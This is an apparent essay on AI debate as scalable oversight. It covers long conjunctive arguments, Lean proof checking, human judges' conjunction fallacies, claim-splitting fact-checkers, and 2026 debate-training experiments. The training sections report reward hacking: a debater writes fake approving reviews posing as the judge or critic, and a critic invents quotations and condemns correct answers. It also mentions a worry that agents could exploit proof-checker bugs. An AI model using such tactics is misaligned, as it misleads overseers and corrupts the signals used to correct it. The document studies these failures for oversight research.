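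Irving pointed out in the discussion with Barnes that algebra of this sort can also give any argument plenty of independent evidence. However, Alice may not know whether the resulting claims are true. This is one reason the protocols require an honest Alice to know the answers to her own subclaims.

### Long conjunctions that are true

A mathematical proof is a conjunction of its steps. If Alice defends a correct proof of a million steps by splitting it in half twenty times, she wins. But if one step were false, she would still win all but about one in a million debates, so her victory is almost no evidence that the proof is correct.

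Claims about software can be even longer conjunctions. "This program never crashes" means that it doesn't crash on the first possible input, doesn't crash on the second, and so on. If inputs can be up to 64 megabytes, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Programmers usually test a few thousand or a few million of them, so they check only a small part of the conjunction and can easily miss a single bad input.

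Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional careless answers, but it doesn't make a long conjunction less sensitive, and neither does extra evidence in prover-estimator debate. Taking nine judgements on each of ten steps raises the score from 10 to 18.

Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that people should distrust an argument that fails if any one piece of evidence is wrong, when each piece is a matter of fuzzy human judgement. This concern applies little to a proof whose steps all follow fixed rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest requiring debaters to supply machine-checkable proofs for all mathematical subclaims and to use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide this way.

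### Sending proofs to a computer

The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so the sensitivity of the argument no longer matters. The lower bound isn't an obstacle either, because the kernel can check the whole proof without human input.

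Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs in this form. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude formalized one of the best-known proofs in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, the reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and he needed about a year to repair it. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. This version has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

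That project translated a proof that mathematicians already accepted. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge made it with Claude and published it only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has 17 million lines. If each line were one step, random checks would need about 51 million draws for a 95% chance of finding a single error. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several programs had checked all of it.

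The method has also been applied to ordinary software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). They cover all inputs under 64 megabytes, so they settle conjunctions that no amount of testing could.

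When a proof checker is used, everything depends on it, and a bug in its kernel may let a false proof pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker that comes with a formal proof of consistency, and a translation of that checker into another programming language. A bug in the first language's compiler is unlikely to exist in the second's. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both versions on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with Lean's official kernel and several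 third-party checkers.

### What the checker leaves to people

A checker can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what Alice says it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this statement would pass the checker, but a different mistake can make a statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

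Code can also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a judge who heard only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily be misled.

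For the Riemann hypothesis, this problem was small. Experts had already written and vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other theorems need many definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. A mistake in any definition could change what the theorem says, so the reader must again rely on a long conjunction of claims, though a far shorter one than the proof.

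Debate could be useful for this remaining part. Bob has to find a definition that differs from the usual one, rather than a flaw among millions of proof steps. He can often demonstrate the difference with a small example, as Buzzard does with zero, and the judge can check the example without reading the proof.

The software proofs leave a similar gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to particular test programs and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Suppose Alice claims that one of these libraries won't crash in a company's product. Her argument might have three parts: the formal proof is valid, the model matches the company's computers, and the product uses the library only in ways that the test programs cover. The argument is still a conjunction, but its score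 is 3, and a checker settles the first part.

No comparable shortcut exists for a long conjunction whose parts all require human judgement. In a contract of 10,000 clauses, a single badly worded one may cost the client a fortune, and no formal rule determines whether a clause is fair or clear. If Alice claims that every clause is sound, the score is 10,000. She could instead claim that at least 99% are sound, which scores just under 100 if she says each clause is sound. A few hundred random checks would probably expose this weaker claim if it were false. But the client would still not know whether the contract contains a clause that could cost them a fortune.

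## How limited judges handle compound arguments

Splitting a compound statement into parts helps only if the judge can use the parts. Some protocols require little of the judge. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, for example, the judge decides only one claim. But the last round under OpenAI's 2020 rules can still contain several claims, and in a free-form debate the judge has to weigh everything both sides have said.

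### Bets on several events

People misjudge compound events even when they know the probability of every part. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe three of the bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the player draws marbles and puts each one back before drawing the next.

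| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the worse bet both times. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimate conjunctions and underestimate disjunctions. The chances differ by only about two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

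A judge who overestimates the probability of conjunctions and underestimates that of disjunctions will favour whichever debater presents a long argument. If Alice makes an argument with ten steps, the judge will be too confident that all ten are correct. Bob can reply that at least one step must be wrong, but that claim is a disjunction, so the judge will underestimate its probability.

### The Linda problem

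*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

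A person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people still ranked the longer description as more probable, including 85% of a group of doctoral students at Stanford's business school who had taken advanced courses in probability and statistics. Tversky and Kahneman also tested undergraduates with no background in statistics and graduate students with some, and they used a second character, Bill, who was supposedly an accountant and played jazz. In all 12 comparisons, people ranked the conjunction above its less likely part.

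Their explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. When 88 other students ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted them, 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last. Adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the statement fit Linda better but less likely to be true. A debater can use the same effect. "The lodge is full because a wedding party has booked it" may sound more believable than "The lodge is full", but it adds a claim that could be false.

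Critics have objected that people may read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their ranking need not be a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman had also tested people who saw only one of the two statements, so nothing in the list suggested this contrast. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reports that, among 86 participants, the feminist bank teller had a mean rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded the shorter statement to say Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, 57% of participants still rated the conjunction as more probable.

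Another objection is that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. Asking about numbers of people avoids this ambiguity and reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did.

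Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the Linda experiment with a small payment for the right answer, and significantly fewer people committed the fallacy than in the original study. Even fewer did so when participants could discuss the question, especially in groups of three. Debate judges might therefore do better in panels than alone, although Linda's two-part description is much easier to discuss than a technical argument.

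### Averaging the parts

People make the corresponding mistake with "or". A disjunction must be at least as likely as each of its parts. In the two studies in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people very often rate it lower. The errors looked as though participants were averaging the probabilities of the parts. They had not misread "A or B" as "A or B, but not both".

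Averaging the probabilities of claims would make it easy to hide a weak one. For example, if Alice has one claim with a 60% chance of being true, she could raise the average by adding independent claims at 99% each.

| Alice's argument | Average of the parts | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| The weak claim alone | 60% | 60% |
| The weak claim and one strong claim | 80% | 59% |
| The weak claim and nine strong claims | 95% | 55% |

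When claims are joined by "and", adding a safe claim makes the argument slightly less likely to be true but raises the confidence of a judge who averages the claims' probabilities. With "or", averaging penalises an honest debater for giving an extra reason. If a lodge has an 80% chance of having space and a campsite independently has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one has space is 88%, but the average is 60%.

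Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested two ways to improve people's estimates of how likely events are to occur together. More experience with the single events helped people tell more likely conjunctions from less likely ones, but they still overestimated the probabilities. Memory aids that kept the probabilities of the parts in view reduced the overestimation. A debate protocol can go further and have a program multiply the probabilities, but the program must account for how the parts depend on each other.

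People also have trouble weighing several pieces of evidence, which matters for arguments that rest on a majority vote. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third another. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws twelve red and eight white. The second sample is better evidence that the urn is mostly red, with odds of 16 to 1 compared with 8 to 1 for the first, but most people choose the first because a larger share of it is red. A judge who reasons this way would find a vote of four papers to one more convincing than a vote of twelve to eight, even if all the papers were independent and equally reliable.

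Tversky and Kahneman add that people are most confident when all the evidence agrees, which often happens because the pieces overlap. Independent evidence allows more accurate predictions but is more likely to conflict. If Alice supports a claim with three reports that all copy one press release, the judge may find them more convincing than three independent reports that differ on details.

### Splitting a text before checking it

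Language models increasingly act as judges, and many fact-checking systems split a text into single claims for a model to check. FActScore, a 2023 method, breaks a model-written biography into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a reference source supports. Splitting a text into short claims was meant to make checking easier for models.

Early results from splitting claims into parts were mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in accuracy when GPT-4 checked each part separately. Claims typically had two to four parts, so splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four.

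Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, explain why results vary. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Splitting reduces the complexity from *k*ₒ to *k*<sub>d</sub>, but bad splits and irrelevant search results introduce errors at a combined rate *E*. If the rate of search errors for the whole text is *e*, splitting helps when

*A*(*k*<sub>d</sub>) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*).

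Suppose *e* is zero. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on single claims benefits if *E* is below 25%. A strong checker that improves from 90% to 95% benefits only if *E* is below about 5%.

Their experiments fit this account. Splitting Wikipedia claims with FActScore's method raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%.) Splitting helped long texts more than short ones. For one-sentence texts, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six subclaims, but fell back to 0.62 with nine.

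Hu and colleagues also list how splitting goes wrong. A model may leave out a key detail, use words such as "they" without saying who is meant, repeat itself, or change the meaning. It may also drop the causal or logical link between two parts. In a debate, this link can be the argument's weak point, and a judge who checks only the listed parts would miss it. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for such errors and revise its own subclaims, accuracy improved on all three datasets they tested. But *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that a model repairing its own subclaims can create new compound claims while splitting old ones.

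The rule for combining the checker's verdicts on each part also affects which texts are accepted. If one wrong rejection is enough to reject the whole text, a checker that correctly accepts 95% of true parts will accept only 81% of true claims with four independent parts. Hu and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the checker's scores and accept the text if it is above 0.5. But this rule doesn't require every part to pass. If nine parts score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.67, so the text is accepted even though one part's score indicates that it is probably false.

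### What newer studies of splitting found

Newer models have not removed the trade-off. Using short, difficult claims supplied with evidence, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared checking each claim whole with three ways of splitting it. Checking claims whole did best with both of the main models tested. The larger model's F1 score was 0.862, compared with 0.811 to 0.859 when claims were split, and the smaller model's was 0.876, compared with 0.815 to 0.835.

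One problem with splitting compound claims is that the parts can lose context. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." A strict splitter turns this into several facts, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. A checker might reject that fact because a source that includes the overseas departments gives a higher number. Liu and colleagues keep the date and the exclusion attached to the main fact as qualifiers, which the checker can mark as wrong individually. This worked better overall than the other two ways of splitting, but it was still too strict, since one rejected detail could cause a whole claim to be rejected even though the evidence supported it.

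Splitting an argument can also draw attention to the wrong parts. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that dividing claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy in tests. Some of the questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. Dishonest debaters could deliberately cause the same problem by filling an argument with true but irrelevant parts.

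But if a statement with several parts is left whole, a checker may accept all of it because the evidence supports some of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error, which splitting is meant to prevent. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the best degree of splitting also depends on the checker. It proposes adjusting how finely a system splits claims according to the checker's confidence, which closely tracked the checker's accuracy.

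Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the evidence for each part makes a difference. They took 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news, split them into 1,169 subclaims, and had annotators label each subclaim and mark the evidence for it. A language model then judged the original claims. They scored its judgments by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

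| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims with its own evidence for each, but no labels | 0.549 |

Only the third arrangement was clearly better than judging the claim whole. When a model rather than the annotators supplied the labels, the score was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Akhter and colleagues argue that a checker should abstain when unsure, because a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. Their results give this only limited support, because a checker that abstained on 35% of subclaims led to a slightly lower score (0.584) than one that abstained on 16%.

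The 0.627 is also low for a model that was given labels showing which parts are true. Some of the errors may come from disagreements between the old labels for the claims and the new ones for the subclaims. But the model also had to infer how the parts combined. Akhter and colleagues left a comparison with fixed rules such as "and" and "or" to later work. Debate protocols with an agreed aggregator would avoid this step. They would also have Bob point to evidence against a particular part, which is closer to the arrangement that worked. However, none of these studies included an opponent.

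### Weak judges in free-form debates

Most experiments with debates between language models include an opponent but no claim-by-claim rules, so nobody has to name a disputed part of an argument and follow it into the next round. OpenAI used such rules in physics debates between people but published no accuracy figures. In the free-form experiments of 2023 and 2024, debate helped most when debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports smaller gains in tasks such as mathematics and coding.

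The 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also uses free-form debate. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a question. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees, and both then give two short speeches. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right. For comparison, the judge sometimes hears only the proposer argue for its answer, or sees the answer with no arguments.

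The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about coloured grids, and later added competition mathematics. A program could check the answers, so they knew when the judge was wrong. They measured macro-F1 because judges tend to approve whatever an adviser defends. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Single adviser | Debate |
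|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
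| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat the single adviser in both logic pairings and for the larger Qwen models on code. With simpler instructions for the judge, that gain on code fell from 14 points to 7. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairings on code. In mathematics, debate did better partly because the adviser it was compared with misled the judges. Judges who saw only the answer did about as well as judges did after a debate between the gpt-oss models, and better than they did after one between the smaller Qwen models.

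Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right answers as before. On code, a critic can refute a wrong program with one input that makes it fail, so the judge has only one small case to check.

### The ability threshold

Debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability, but this ability was different from being able to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and gained 14 points from debate, while the smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

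Elasky and his co-authors suggest that debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the debates of the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. For gpt-oss on code, this figure was 82% with a single adviser but 31% in debates, where the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show which one matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

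Speeches after the critic's opening didn't help. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and that opening gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. By contrast, in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped a deliberately weakened judge more than the standard one.

The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than the figures for checking suggest. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge classified 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers thought the judges probably often agreed with the critic without checking.

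That would be dangerous if the critic wanted to mislead the judge. A critic that wins only when the judge rejects the proposer's answer has a reason to attack correct answers too. In this study, the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and one reader objected that this made the setup closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate.

In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, from February 2026, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming problem, and the weaker GPT-5-nano could accept both, one or neither. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 62% of the time if the models defended their solutions separately, but only 11% of the time if they debated. The researchers think the judge watched two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluded that one must be right. In its 2020 rules, OpenAI told judges to make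 a similar assumption, that at least one debater was completely honest.

Debate did worse than separate advice in 11 of the 16 conditions in that experiment and better in one. The exception was a set of logic puzzles with one proposer and one critic, where the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that scored highest. This raised the judge's accuracy after a debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Selecting speeches is only a rough substitute for training, since it leaves the proposed solutions unchanged.

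## What debaters learn when trained to win

Elasky and Nakasako's debaters could only choose among speeches they might have written anyway. Training changes the model, so a tactic that wins an occasional debate can become one the model uses regularly. In 2026, three groups trained language models on debates before a judge, and a fourth imitated training by picking the best of many samples.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

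Kenton and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which closed 45% of an accuracy gap. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems alone, slightly more than the debater could before training. It voted eight times on each debate. Both debaters could reason privately at any length, but Bob's visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

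| What Alice's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's votes on her solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's votes after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or about 45%. This is a rough estimate because only one run used the known answers, compared with three runs for the judge alone and four for debate.

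Alice's accuracy after its peak matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then. When Alice trained against the judge alone, reward hacking set in and her accuracy fell, but with debate it levelled off.

### One unexamined step

Without Bob, Alice learned to write reviews of her own solutions. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained passages in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

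One of these solutions shows how a single bad step can go unnoticed among good ones. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, in order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. How many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters after lunch?

Alice argued that any selection of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that each selection can come off the pile in only one order. Both claims are true, but she also wrongly assumed that letter 9 arrives before the secretary types any of the remaining letters. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive later and be typed between two others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the total is 704.

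Alice then wrote lines for "Bob" in which he approved five numbered points and found no flaws. The judge checked the 128 selections, repeated the assumption about letter 9 without questioning it, and accepted the answer.

A real Bob has a reason to look for such a step. In another problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob argued only that the quantity couldn't, because the equation would then have one real solution instead of the three it needs. The judge confirmed this and rejected Alice's answer.

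Bob's instructions called for this kind of critique. He was to find the one error that changed the outcome and leave out minor issues. But no rule confined the debate to the step he named, and the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was. In the 2018 theory, a refuted step settles the debate, but here an answer can be right even if a step is wrong, so a judge who finds a flaw may still have to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

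### What Bob learned

Bob's standard instructions also told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely did. His reward was the share of votes that went against Alice. If he confirmed a correct solution, he could expect almost nothing, whereas an objection that swayed one vote in eight earned him 0.125. In some runs, he was instead told to argue against Alice as strongly as possible, and he ended up behaving the same way.

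He learned two main kinds of critique. In the first, he pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify. In the second, he complained about the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't specify whether the numbers were real or complex. His complaints about wording won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

Bob can also cast doubt on a step without claiming that it is wrong. In one debate, he only asked the judge to look closely at how Alice had calculated a derivative. The derivative was correct. An objection like this contains no claim for Alice to refute, so it can't be false. Under the OpenAI rules, Bob would have had to state an objection that could become the subject of the next round.

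Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. He then invented quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the standard judge, but in her reply she wrote in capital letters and made accusations of her own.

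The word limit was essential. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training normally produces a critic who fools the judge unless something restrains the players.

Such tricks may generalize faster in training than mathematical skill does. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, Alice's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than her ability to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge's weakness may be much the same on every question, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few.

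### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment from July 2026, in which the critic did learn to fool the judge. One Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both debaters, and the problems came from the harder levels of an older mathematics benchmark. In one version, Alice proposed a solution and Bob criticised it. In the other, Alice could then reply, but Bob had the last word. The main judge was a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

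With this judge, Alice's final accuracy in both versions was between what she reached when trained on the judge's approval alone and when trained on the right answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods gave similar results. Each curve came from a single run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

In the longer version, the weak judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. He often began by agreeing that the solution looked right, then called it wrong in his final turn.

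Alice's accuracy still kept rising. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced the ones that scored above their average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones, so Alice learns to produce more of them. She would stop learning only if the judge's verdicts were no longer related to whether solutions were correct.

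A debate can therefore improve Alice's answers even when its verdicts are unreliable. But this judge would have badly misled anyone who used the verdicts themselves, for example to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

### Picking the best of many critiques

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same roles in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker Qwen model judged the results. Choosing whichever of ten or twenty solutions did best with the judge imitates the pressure that training puts on Alice, and choosing the most damaging critique does the same for Bob.

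The main results cover 28 questions of three kinds: programming problems, puzzles about coloured grids, and proofs in the Lean language. (The judge had to assess the proofs by reading them, although Lean could have checked them.)

- With no critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems and raised it by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles.
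- Adding a critic stopped the decline on the programming problems and also reduced the problem on the proofs.
- Adding a reply by Alice raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the proofs, she won more often but was right less often.
- Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to accuracy compared with using ordinary ones.

The last result is awkward for debate, which is supposed to work because the opponent gets stronger too. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of a solution helped a great deal. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems where Alice could reply.

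Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary tests, where debates against a critic that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of twenty solutions applies only mild pressure, while a model in a long training run has many chances to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also says that stronger pressure on Alice might require a stronger critic.

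### Objections are compound statements too

The critics in the Arcadia Alignment study were told to name one to three flaws and never to concede. An objection that lists three flaws works like an "or" because it succeeds if any one of them holds, so Alice has to answer all three.

In one example, the program being critiqued was wrong, but even the strongest critic couldn't find an input that made it fail. The critic listed three flaws anyway. Under the second, it admitted that the part it criticized was "correct in isolation". Under the third, it offered a "concrete failing case", worked through it, and found that the program gave the right result.

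This habit can also hurt an honest Bob. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the judge could see critics searching for flaws. The critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the researchers note, the judge had good reason to distrust them.

Another example shows that a winning objection can rest on a false claim. A program used an incorrect formula to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique found no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the case of a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and wrongly said the correct number was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

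Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The critique correctly concluded that the formula is wrong, but its own figure is also wrong. The correct number is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other neighbour takes four more steps on average.

A strict claim-by-claim rule could have reversed this verdict. If Alice could pick one claim in Bob's objection and make the debate depend on it, she could pick "the correct number is 4", refute it, and win even though the program is faulty. Bob would have been safer saying only that the number isn't 6, which is true and enough to support his objection.

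### Why prover-estimator training failed

Of these experiments, only Guan and Hou's breaks Alice's answer into subclaims. They used the prover-estimator protocol, in which Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims and Alice chooses which one to pursue. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Both debaters started as copies of the same Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the first runs and 3 or 8 billion in later ones. Stronger models decided the final subclaims by majority vote.

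Bob's training rewarded him for probabilities close to these verdicts, and Alice's rewarded her for exposing his mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Neither improved reliably. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate his probabilities were all close to 50%, even though he could read the passage. Alice's average reward was negative or close to zero.

Guan and Hou compare these results with what the theory requires:

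| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | They fluctuated and did not steadily improve |
| Small errors in the subclaims barely affect the larger claim | The subclaims drifted away from the larger claim |
| Each side finds a good response to the other | Alice's model hardly changed |
| The final verdicts are reliable | Rewards were only weakly related to correctness |

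They think these failures reinforced each other. Incoherent subclaims made the final verdicts noisy, the noise kept Bob from learning, and Alice then had no clear signal to learn from.

The paper concludes that the protocol's incentives don't work in this kind of training, and that the problem isn't just scale. The evidence for this is weak. The abstract describes agents that learned to exploit Bob's weaknesses, but the paper's measurements show that Alice's model barely changed. It was updated only once every five rounds, or 20 times in a 100-round run. The debates were also short, and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw, so they didn't show whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

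In the sample debate, Alice's first subclaim didn't represent her answer, and her second wasn't directly connected to the first. The theory assumes that the subclaims settle the larger claim, but this training didn't directly reward Alice for making sure they did. Guan and Hou suggest restricting her to a few types of subclaim, such as a quotation from the passage or a statement that one claim follows from another. They also suggest training Bob alone until his probabilities are reliable before letting Alice learn to play against him.

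### Does Bob have to be honest?

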